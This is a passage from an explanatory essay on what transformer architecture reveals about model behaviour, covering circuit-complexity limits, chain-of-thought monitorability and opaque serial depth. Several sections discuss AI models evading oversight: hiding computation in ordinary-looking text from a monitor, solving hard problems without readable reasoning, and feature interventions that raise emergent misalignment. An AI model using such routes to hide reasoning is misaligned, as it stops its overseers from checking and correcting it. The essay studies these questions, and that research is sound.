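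For medicine and home repairs, a single line fitted all five models with an $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. One of the five, Falcon Mamba, has no attention, so the pattern can't depend on attention. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice, though it was 0.94 for excessive flattery. We can use the formula without knowing the learned algorithm, but we have to fine-tune the model and measure $p$ first. The formula also predicts only a rate, not which questions will get an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues made some progress on that, finding that the activations a question produced before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful the answers were afterwards.

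Researchers have also become quite good at changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it pushes an ordinary model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed single features in four open models, which raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62 per cent and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per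 cent.

These experiments are better evidence than the disabled transistors, because the researchers had an idea of what the directions stood for, and some tested it by both adding and removing the effect. Still, people can know where to intervene to change a model's behaviour without knowing how the model works, just as Jonas and Kording could reliably stop Donkey Kong. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing one model's activations had the most effect in its middle layers. But when they fine-tuned only three layers at a time, unsafe behaviour generally spread more readily from the early layers. For medicine and home repairs, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The best layers for intervening may therefore differ from the layers where training spreads the behaviour most.

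### What remains once the word is fixed

Much of the dispute disappears when people say which of these abilities they mean by "understanding". If they mean a grasp of the principles, Guest and colleagues are right, and Gyges and Keller and Eisenmann largely agree with them. If they mean the ability to predict or control a model, Guest and colleagues already conceded the point in their remark about pendulums and databases. They may have conceded too much about control, since some of the interventions work well.

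One disagreement goes beyond the meaning of "understanding". Guest and colleagues also write that experts "do indeed grasp the computational properties of these systems". Whether a network computes AND or OR is surely a computational property, but knowing the operations doesn't tell us which one it computes. Unless someone has also studied the weights, the claim holds only for properties shared by every network with the same architecture. Guest and colleagues might accept this and call everything else data, but their critics would still want the rest explained.

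The answer affects what is worth studying. If the weights contain only data about the world, scientists would do better to study the world or the training text. If they also contain methods that nobody wrote down, people can learn things from the network that they couldn't learn from the text or the architecture. The transformer that learned to add using trigonometry is a clear case, because its training examples contained only numbers and their sums.

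## What can be proved about a transformer before looking at its weights

The small two-input network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, whatever its weights are. Mathematicians have also proved facts about transformers that hold for any weights. These facts are the best evidence for the view that Guest and colleagues defend, because anyone who knows the architecture can prove them without studying a trained model. A few follow directly from how the operations connect, while others need long proofs and depend on assumptions about rounding and the length of the text.

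### What the connections guarantee

In a standard transformer, no position receives information from later tokens, so at every layer the vector at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens. If a user pastes in a contract and then asks about its termination clause, the model computes the same vectors for the contract whatever the question is. It can combine the contract with the question only at positions from the question onwards, by attending back to the contract.

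Only text carries over from one call of the model to another. Software often stores keys and values to save time, but the model would compute the same numbers again from the same text. A chatbot that remembers its users relies on notes that other software adds to the text. A standard model therefore can't begin a scheme in one conversation and continue it in another unless something written connects the two. It can still show the same tendencies in both, because the weights are the same.

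The number of layers is also fixed. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers whether it is completing "2 + 2 =" or an equation nobody has solved. A longer text adds comparisons within each attention layer, but these can run in parallel, so the number of successive steps hardly grows.

### Different texts, different vectors

Many of a transformer's operations can give the same result for different inputs. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, for example, and so is the average of 0 and 4. It would be natural to expect two different texts to end up as the same vector now and then. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the final vector at the last position for the text $s$ and the weights $\theta$, then with probability one

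$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

The proof starts with two particular texts and considers the squared distance between their vectors,

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

as a function of the weights. This function is built from additions, multiplications, exponentials and other very smooth operations. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues describe one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different vectors, so $h$ isn't zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, and these have no chance of landing exactly on a set without volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that training can't move the weights there, because each step stretches and bends the space of possible weights but doesn't flatten a region that has volume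 into one that has none.

They then made billions of comparisons between the vectors of different texts in six models and found no two the same. They also wrote a program that recovers a text from one layer's vectors at all its positions. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until the vector matches, then does the same at each later position. For a hundred tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about five million attempts.

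The theorem doesn't hold if someone gives two tokens the same row in the embedding table, because the model then can't tell them apart. The proof also requires smooth functions, which excludes the ReLU of the original transformer and the routing step in a mixture of experts. Finally, it treats the entries of a vector as exact numbers, but computers round them. A vector of GPT-3's width with 16 bits per entry can take $2^{196{,}608}$ different values. There are more possible texts of about 12,600 tokens than that, so some of them would have to share a vector. Many current models accept much longer texts.

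Even where the theorem holds, it reveals little about behaviour. A comma in a long prompt changes the final vector, but the model may give the same answer with or without it. The theorem shows that the vector contains the information, but whether that information affects the answer depends on the weights.

### One forward pass as a circuit

Other proofs concern what a model can work out in a single forward pass. Theorists compare the pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. The circuits used here have AND and OR gates, which can take any number of inputs; NOT gates, which reverse their only input; and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time,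 so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a different circuit for each input length $n$. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth at every length and a size that grows no faster than some power of $n$.

A fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can determine whether an odd number of its inputs are 1, however many inputs it has. Suppose there are three. A majority gate outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. With two extra inputs that are always 1, it outputs 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and with two extra inputs that are always 0, it outputs 1 only if all three are. The number of 1s is odd if there is at least one but not at least two, or if there are three. For a million inputs, the same method needs many more gates but no more levels. Circuits with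 only AND, OR and NOT gates make up a weaker class, AC⁰, and theorists have proved that they can't even compute a majority if their depth is fixed and their size grows no faster than a power of $n$.

Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies within TC⁰. The proofs replace each operation with a small circuit. Attention has to average $n$ numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do in a fixed number of levels. A model with $L$ layers becomes a stack of $L$ circuit blocks, and since $L$ doesn't grow with the text, neither does the total depth. The argument doesn't use the values of the weights, so it covers every model with that architecture, trained or not.

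TC⁰ is part of LOGSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. LOGSPACE is part of PTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of $n$. Theorists believe that both classes are much larger than TC⁰. If so, an ordinary computer can easily solve some problems that no transformer of fixed depth can solve in a single pass for inputs of every length.

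A likely example is deciding whether two stations on a railway map are connected. The obvious method is to start at one station, mark its neighbours, then mark their neighbours, and continue until no new stations are left to mark. On a large map, this takes many successive steps. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a version in which the model has to say which of two stations is connected to a third. They proved that if TC⁰ doesn't contain all of LOGSPACE, a transformer that writes only a fixed number of tokens before answering will do barely better than chance on large maps. Running it many times and taking the most common answer doesn't help, because a circuit of fixed depth can also count the votes.

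Finding the best plan in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making under uncertainty, also seems to need more depth than one pass provides. This limit concerns solving every case in a single pass, so it is weaker than the informal claim that language models can't plan.

### What writing adds

A model that writes out its reasoning can exceed these limits, because each token it writes becomes input to another forward pass. Theorists show this by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each step, one token in the chain of thought records the symbol the machine wrote, its new internal state and the direction it moved.

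The difficulty is that the model has no tape, only a list of past steps. To find the symbol at the machine's current place, it has to do the following:

1. Add up all the movements so far to get the current place on the tape.
2. Find the most recent step at which the machine was at that place.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Suppose the machine starts at place 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The movements add up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so it is now at place 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so it now reads B. Attention can both add up the movements and find the last visit, so one forward pass is enough for each step of the machine.

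According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME if the length of their chain of thought can grow like any fixed power of $n$. They can't solve more, because an ordinary computer can run all the forward passes in a number of steps that also grows like a fixed power of $n$. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the model stays within TC⁰.

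Mirtaheri and colleagues estimated how much writing the railway problem requires when the map consists of two separate lines. They made the simplifying assumption that a model can look up the neighbours of only one station at a time. If each line has 20 links, a model that makes 19 lookups is always right, but one that makes 9 or fewer is right exactly half the time. When they tested real models on related maps, they found that making up for a slightly shorter chain of thought often took many extra attempts. They also found that a model trained by trial and error on this problem gradually wrote longer chains.

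### What the proofs assume

The proofs about TC⁰ usually assume that the number of bits in each activation grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which means around 20 bits for a text of a million tokens. Real models use a fixed number, often 16 or 8. With fixed precision, a single pass falls within the weaker class AC⁰. The reason is easiest to see in attention. If the smallest positive number a computer can store is 0.001 and a head spreads its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens, each token should get a weight of 0.0001, which rounds to zero.

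Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, worked out exactly what a transformer can recognise if it has softmax attention, fixed precision and no positional encoding. It can check whether certain symbols have appeared, and in what order, but it can't return to a state it has left. It therefore can't check that brackets match, even if they are nested only a few levels deep. Li and Cotterell also trained small transformers on problems within and beyond these limits. On texts longer than those in training, the models made no mistakes on problems within the limits and some mistakes on every problem beyond them.

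Chain of thought helps even with coarse rounding, provided the model can be larger. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) built transformers that simulate Turing machines using numbers as coarse as those in real models. The depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. In a Sudoku experiment, small models that wrote one long chain of thought began to fail once the chain grew long enough. Making the models larger helped, as the proofs suggest, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Models of the same size that periodically summarised their work and continued from the summary alone solved very hard puzzles reliably.

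Training may still fail to find the weights these proofs describe. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train even on some simple problems they can solve in theory. Proofs of what a model can't do avoid this problem because they hold for any weights training might produce.

A second assumption is that the text can grow without limit. Any real model has a maximum text length, so it can receive only finitely many inputs, and a circuit of fixed depth could look up the right answer to each in a huge table. Membership in TC⁰ therefore rules out nothing for texts up to a given length. Together with a proof that the classes differ, it would show that a fixed architecture must fail at some size as the problems get larger, but not at what size.

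The third assumption is that the classes differ. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals PTIME as an open question. If the two were equal, every problem in PTIME would have fixed-depth circuits, and the argument that a single pass can't solve the railway problem would fail. The proof that a single pass stays within TC⁰ would still be correct, but it would rule out much less.

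Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu avoided this assumption in 2024 with a proof about looking things up in sequence. In such a task, the answer from one list is what the model has to look up in the next. A model with $L$ layers fails at a task of this kind with $L$ stages whenever

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in a layer, $d$ the width of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the text. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated when this applies to real models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, $Hdp$ is $28 \times 128 \times 16 = 57{,}344$. If it had a single layer, the text would have to be at least $57{,}344^{16}$ tokens long, or about $10^{76}$. With its actual 28 layers, the required length is a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits. The theorem needs no unproved assumption,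 but it never applies to a text that anyone could write down.

Kurtulush nevertheless found the pattern the theory suggests when testing three small models with and without written reasoning. On school maths problems, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23 per cent right when it had to answer at once and 91 per cent when it could write out its working. On multiple-choice science questions, which mostly require recalling a fact, it got 90.5 per cent either way. Accuracy without written reasoning also fell as the problems required more steps in sequence. On programming tasks, writing out the reasoning helped two of the models and made the third much worse. The evidence is only suggestive, because it isn't clear how many steps in sequence each question requires, and the models may have seen some of the science questions in training.

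### Measuring unreadable computation

These limits matter for supervising AI. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks, which would let people check their reasoning by reading it. The transformer's structure supports this argument, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a pass and can return to the first layer only through a token the model has written.

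Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number that can be calculated for a particular model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable step such as a written token. They treat the model as a circuit whose gates do arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and define its depth as

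$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute the same function $f$ as the model, and $P$ ranges over the paths through $C$. The circuits cannot be vastly larger than the model, because otherwise a table of all possible answers would count as a shallow circuit.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

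- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds up the results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds up the results (2 steps), for a total of 3.

A circuit can add four numbers in two steps by adding them in pairs and then adding the two sums. Adding $n$ numbers this way takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. The upper bound for the whole network is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

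Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. For the version with 1 billion parameters, the bound is $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only 8 steps. At the longest text the model accepts, the bound is 4,490. For the version with 27 billion parameters, it is 11,662. Most of these steps go into adding up long lists of numbers, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning.

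Other designs allow much longer unreadable chains. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. $O$ means the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reads back only written tokens | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
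| Recurrent network, which updates a hidden state at each token | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Transformer that feeds its final vectors back in instead of tokens | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Model with a lasting memory made of unreadable vectors | No limit in terms of $L$, $D$ and $T$ |

In a recurrent network, each hidden state depends on the one before, so doubling a long text roughly doubles the depth of the computation. This could matter for current models, since most of Kimi K3's attention layers keep a running summary of the text. But whether depth grows this fast depends on how the model updates the summary. If it only adds something at each token, a circuit can add the terms in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, so a thousand tokens take ten steps instead of a thousand.

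The memory in the last row of the table also removes the guarantee that only text carries over between calls. A model with this memory could continue an unreadable computation from one conversation to the next.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which steps people count as readable, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows. This model fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Positions in the block can draw on later ones, so the rule that no position receives information from later tokens doesn't hold there. Between revisions, the model passes on a draft of the text and a set of vectors that people can't read directly.

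Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated an upper bound of 608,016 if nothing between revisions counts as readable. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. If the intermediate states do count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The 608,016 figure also assumes the model makes all 48 revisions, but it usually stops after 12 to 16. These bounds aren't comparable with the hand-calculated ones for Gemma 3, because they come from an automatic method that gives somewhat higher results.

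To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues replaced each unreadable vector with one built from only a few likely tokens. Performance stayed the same when they kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3 per cent. Most of the tokens above 3 per cent were guesses at the final text at or near that position. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but they warn that the figure may not hold for later models with different designs or training.

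In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule for deciding what is readable. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and if its possible outputs there are still the tokens whose meanings it learned then. The model must also still treat those tokens as that kind of material. Vectors fed back into the model don't count, and neither do blends of several tokens.

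Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, because it depends only on the architecture, the training plan and how they intend to use the model. But this means it ignores most of what later training does to the text, so a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during that training still counts as readable. The measure can show that a new design allows long hidden computations, but a low value doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

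Sheffield and colleagues found that their measure has grown slowly in models with public weights, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Does hard reasoning have to appear in writing?

A transformer can perform only a limited number of successive steps in a single pass, so a task that needs more of them requires writing out intermediate steps. But a task that people find hard may not need more, so the limit doesn't prove that a model has to write to solve it. A student tries one approach to a maths problem, gives up and tries another, whereas a model might try many at once, because depth doesn't limit how much it can do in parallel. The limit also doesn't show how much of the available depth a model uses. An early model could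 have used only a small part of it, leaving later ones room to improve without any change in architecture.

Recent results suggest that this is what happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make supervision possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would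 take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider set of tasks and put the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Even with that long record of past models, the forecast did not predict this one well.

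OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, helps explain the change. They found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the architecture also help. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone probably can't account for the jump from 6 minutes to 40, and better use of the same depth is a likelier explanation. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI also says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this wasn't intentional.

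Part of the original argument still holds. A long enough chain of dependent steps won't fit into one pass, and a project that takes weeks probably contains many such chains. But the theorems don't establish how hard a task must be before a model has to write out its reasoning, and experiments show that this threshold has risen. Someone who relied on the argument in 2025 to supervise a model's reasoning on 20-minute problems could not rely on it for Astra.

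Even when a transformer has to write out its reasoning to solve a task, the text may not reveal that reasoning honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no reader could detect it. They also cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to solve a task had trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor. The architecture allows both outcomes, so those tests are evidence about the particular trained models.

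### Limits on ability, not on aims

No proof that covers all possible weights can show that a model is honest. Suppose a model truthfully answers every yes-or-no question it can solve with a single token, "yes" or "no". Suppose also that its final matrix is separate from its embedding table, as in many models. One row of the final matrix produces the score for "yes" and another produces the score for "no". If someone swaps these two rows, the new model says "no" wherever the old one said "yes", and vice versa. The two models have the same architecture, depth and internal vectors for any given text. Any theorem that holds for all weights therefore applies to both the truthful model and the lying one.

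These theorems limit the abilities of an honest model and a dishonest one equally. If the honest model can't determine in a single pass whether a huge railway map connects two stations, the dishonest one can't either. It therefore can't reliably give the wrong answer, because that would require working out the right one. To find out which of the two models they have, people need to ask it a question they already know the answer to, or look at the weights.

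## Arguments from next-token prediction to behaviour, and how they fared

Most people who argue from a language model's operations to its behaviour start from one plain fact rather than a theorem. They note, for example, that the model writes a single token at a time, and conclude that it can't do some kind of task. Several of these arguments are now old enough to check. LeCun (2024) made three of them in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture: errors build up as an answer gets longer, the models can't plan, and they do only a fixed amount of computation before each output.

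### Compounding errors

Suppose every token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. LeCun reasoned that an answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004 per cent chance. In the slides, LeCun called the models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He recommended abandoning generative models for networks that predict abstract representations of the world.

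In an interview the same year, LeCun acknowledged that treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). But PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the conclusion in September 2025.

The formula $(1-e)^n$ for the chance that an $n$-token answer contains no errors assumes that errors are independent, and this assumption greatly affects the result. If a model gets 1 per cent of its tokens wrong and the errors fall at random, 37 per cent of its 100-token answers contain no errors. If the errors all fall in one answer out of fifty, where half the tokens are wrong, 98 per cent of the answers contain none. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) defends the formula as an upper bound on success, because one error can make the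 next more likely. But if $e$ is an average over all tokens, clustering raises the success rate above the formula's value, because it leaves more answers without errors.

A more careful version of the formula doesn't need independence. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ ruins the answer, given that no earlier token has. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

The chance that a text is free of errors falls as it gets longer, whether a person or a model writes it. It falls exponentially towards zero only if the risk of error at each token stays above some fixed level, and many tokens carry hardly any risk. Once a model has written "The capital of France is Par", the next token is easy to predict. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that reliability depends on a small number of key tokens. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 each carry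 a 1 per cent risk and the rest carry none, the answer has an 82 per cent chance of being correct.

The evidence Arbuzov and colleagues cite doesn't fully support their conclusion. They cite measurements that 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the chance of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With a 9 per cent share, it would be 40 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 0.01 per cent at 10,000. They suppose that the share shrinks as texts get longer, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

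The more serious flaw in the argument is that it leaves out correction. A model can write a wrong estimate, notice the problem and revise it, as a commenter pointed out in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back with probability $c$. If $s_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ steps, then

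$$s_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_t + c\,(1-s_t),$$

and $s_t$ settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent and $c$ at 9 per cent, it settles at 90 per cent, however long the text. LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in support, yet that paper contains this same limit. Dziri and colleagues present it as bad news, because they have in mind models that get back on track only by luck, which makes $c$ small. A model that checks its work can do better.

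Some recent versions of the argument rule out self-correction by definition. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding more tokens never brings an answer closer to the right one. Under that assumption, a model that writes "74, no, 75" has failed even if 75 is right. But assuming that a model will correct its mistakes can be too generous. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), earlier mistakes stay in the text and mislead the model, so the risk of failure grows with every step. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by 1 per cent a step, it reaches about 2 per cent by step 300. The paper offers this as a rough picture and doesn't fit it to data, but it is consistent with the way chatbots sometimes defend their own mistakes.

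Whether correction outweighs this depends on the model and the system around it, and software that checks each step makes a large difference. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right half the time, but a proof checker rejects every mistake and the model has ten independent attempts at each step. It then fails at about one step in a thousand, so it completes a 100-step proof 91 per cent of the time. Without the checker, its chance would be about one in $10^{30}$. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calls LeCun's algebra valid and proposes to test whether a model that includes recovery from errors fits real systems better.

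### Longer tasks

If LeCun is right, models will fail at long tasks, and more of the same engineering won't help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs experiments that come close to testing this prediction. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models try the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how a logistic regression then predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people need. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

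*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Even people who expected fast progress then underestimated it. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one new model had reached about 12 hours, and her forecast already looked much too low. The estimate for that model was very uncertain (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

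These results count against LeCun's claim that the problem can't be fixed, but they don't show that success stops falling as tasks get longer, since a time horizon is a kind of half-life. If a model writes, say, a million tokens during a task at its time horizon, $e$ would have to be about 0.00007 per cent under the formula, some 14,000 times smaller than the 1 per cent in the usual example. Either fatal errors are extremely rare or the models correct most of their mistakes. Developers achieved these results without the redesign LeCun recommended, by training models to reason in writing and giving them tools to test their work.

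The argument still partly holds where mistakes are permanent. An agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, can rewrite a faulty line of code but can't take back a payment. If it makes 200 irreversible decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, it has a 13 per cent chance of making no mistakes. A 50 per cent time horizon also means the model fails half the time at tasks of that length, which is far too often for most work that nobody checks.

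### Planning ahead

LeCun's slides also state that language models "can't plan their answer". The usual argument is that a model that only chooses the next token has no reason to take later ones into account.

Rhyme is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and also make sense. A model that improvised would write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, and published the results on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model replied with a line about hunger that ended in "a starving rabbit".

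When the researchers traced which features had influenced the word "rabbit", they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected to find improvisation. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had activated the features for the two candidate words.

To check that the features mattered, they then suppressed those for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end on, but only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead.

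In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word researchers had added 70 per cent of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's original second line ended in "night". With "green" added, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line didn't rhyme, but it made sense and led up to "green", which is hard to explain if the feature only raised the chance of that word at the last moment.

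A transformer's architecture allows it to plan a rhyme before writing the line. During training, the loss covers every token in a passage, and later positions can use what the model computed at earlier ones. If choosing a rhyme at the line break makes a word seven tokens later easier to predict, training will adjust the weights in favour of choosing it there. Although the model outputs one token at a time, its computation at each position can also prepare for later tokens.

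Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also tested for planning only one line ahead. A model can write down a longer plan and read it back, and models probably rely on this for tasks that would take a person a day.

LeCun's slide also cited a 2022 benchmark on which models of the time did badly at planning problems. These test results were reasonable evidence about those models, but they didn't show that every model that writes one token at a time would do as badly.

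### A fixed amount of computation

A forward pass takes the same amount of arithmetic for all texts of the same length. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, several 17-token prompts, including a question about renewable energy and a number puzzle. The model carried out 109,243,372,873 operations for each. They conclude from this fixed amount of arithmetic that agents must fail at harder tasks.

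Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model of width $d$ performs roughly $N^2 d$ operations on a prompt of $N$ tokens. According to their theorem, if the prompt contains a task that takes $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, a model or an agent "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof uses a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that computers can solve some problems only if they have more time. Sikka and Sikka add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking can take even longer than the task. The press made the claim sound even broader. A typical headline, from an article by Landymore, was *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

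The arithmetic fails for one of the paper's own examples. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the usual method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so the budget is at least

$$N^2 d \ge 4n^4 d,$$

which is more than $n^3$ for every $n$. A model may still get the product wrong, because having enough operations doesn't mean that the weights use them to multiply matrices. The proofs about Boolean circuits are more careful here, since they count how many steps have to happen one after another instead of the total number.

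A larger problem is that the budget applies to one pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Another of the paper's examples is listing every string of length $k$ that can be made from a set of tokens. With two tokens and $k = 10$, there are 1,024 strings containing 10,240 tokens, so the model makes at least 10,240 passes to write them. The total computation grows with the length of the list.

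Sikka and Sikka gave two reasons to doubt that models that reason in writing escape the limit. One is that each step can still do only the same limited amount of computation. This doesn't support their conclusion, because a processor also does very little per instruction, yet it can run long programs by carrying out many instructions. Theorists have proved that a transformer can do the same if its chain of thought is long enough.

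Their other reason, a fair practical one, is that real models can't write enough tokens for many hard tasks. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, and few people would pay a model to write them all out. But an agent can write a short program that prints the moves, and the amount of computation in a forward pass doesn't limit how long that program runs.

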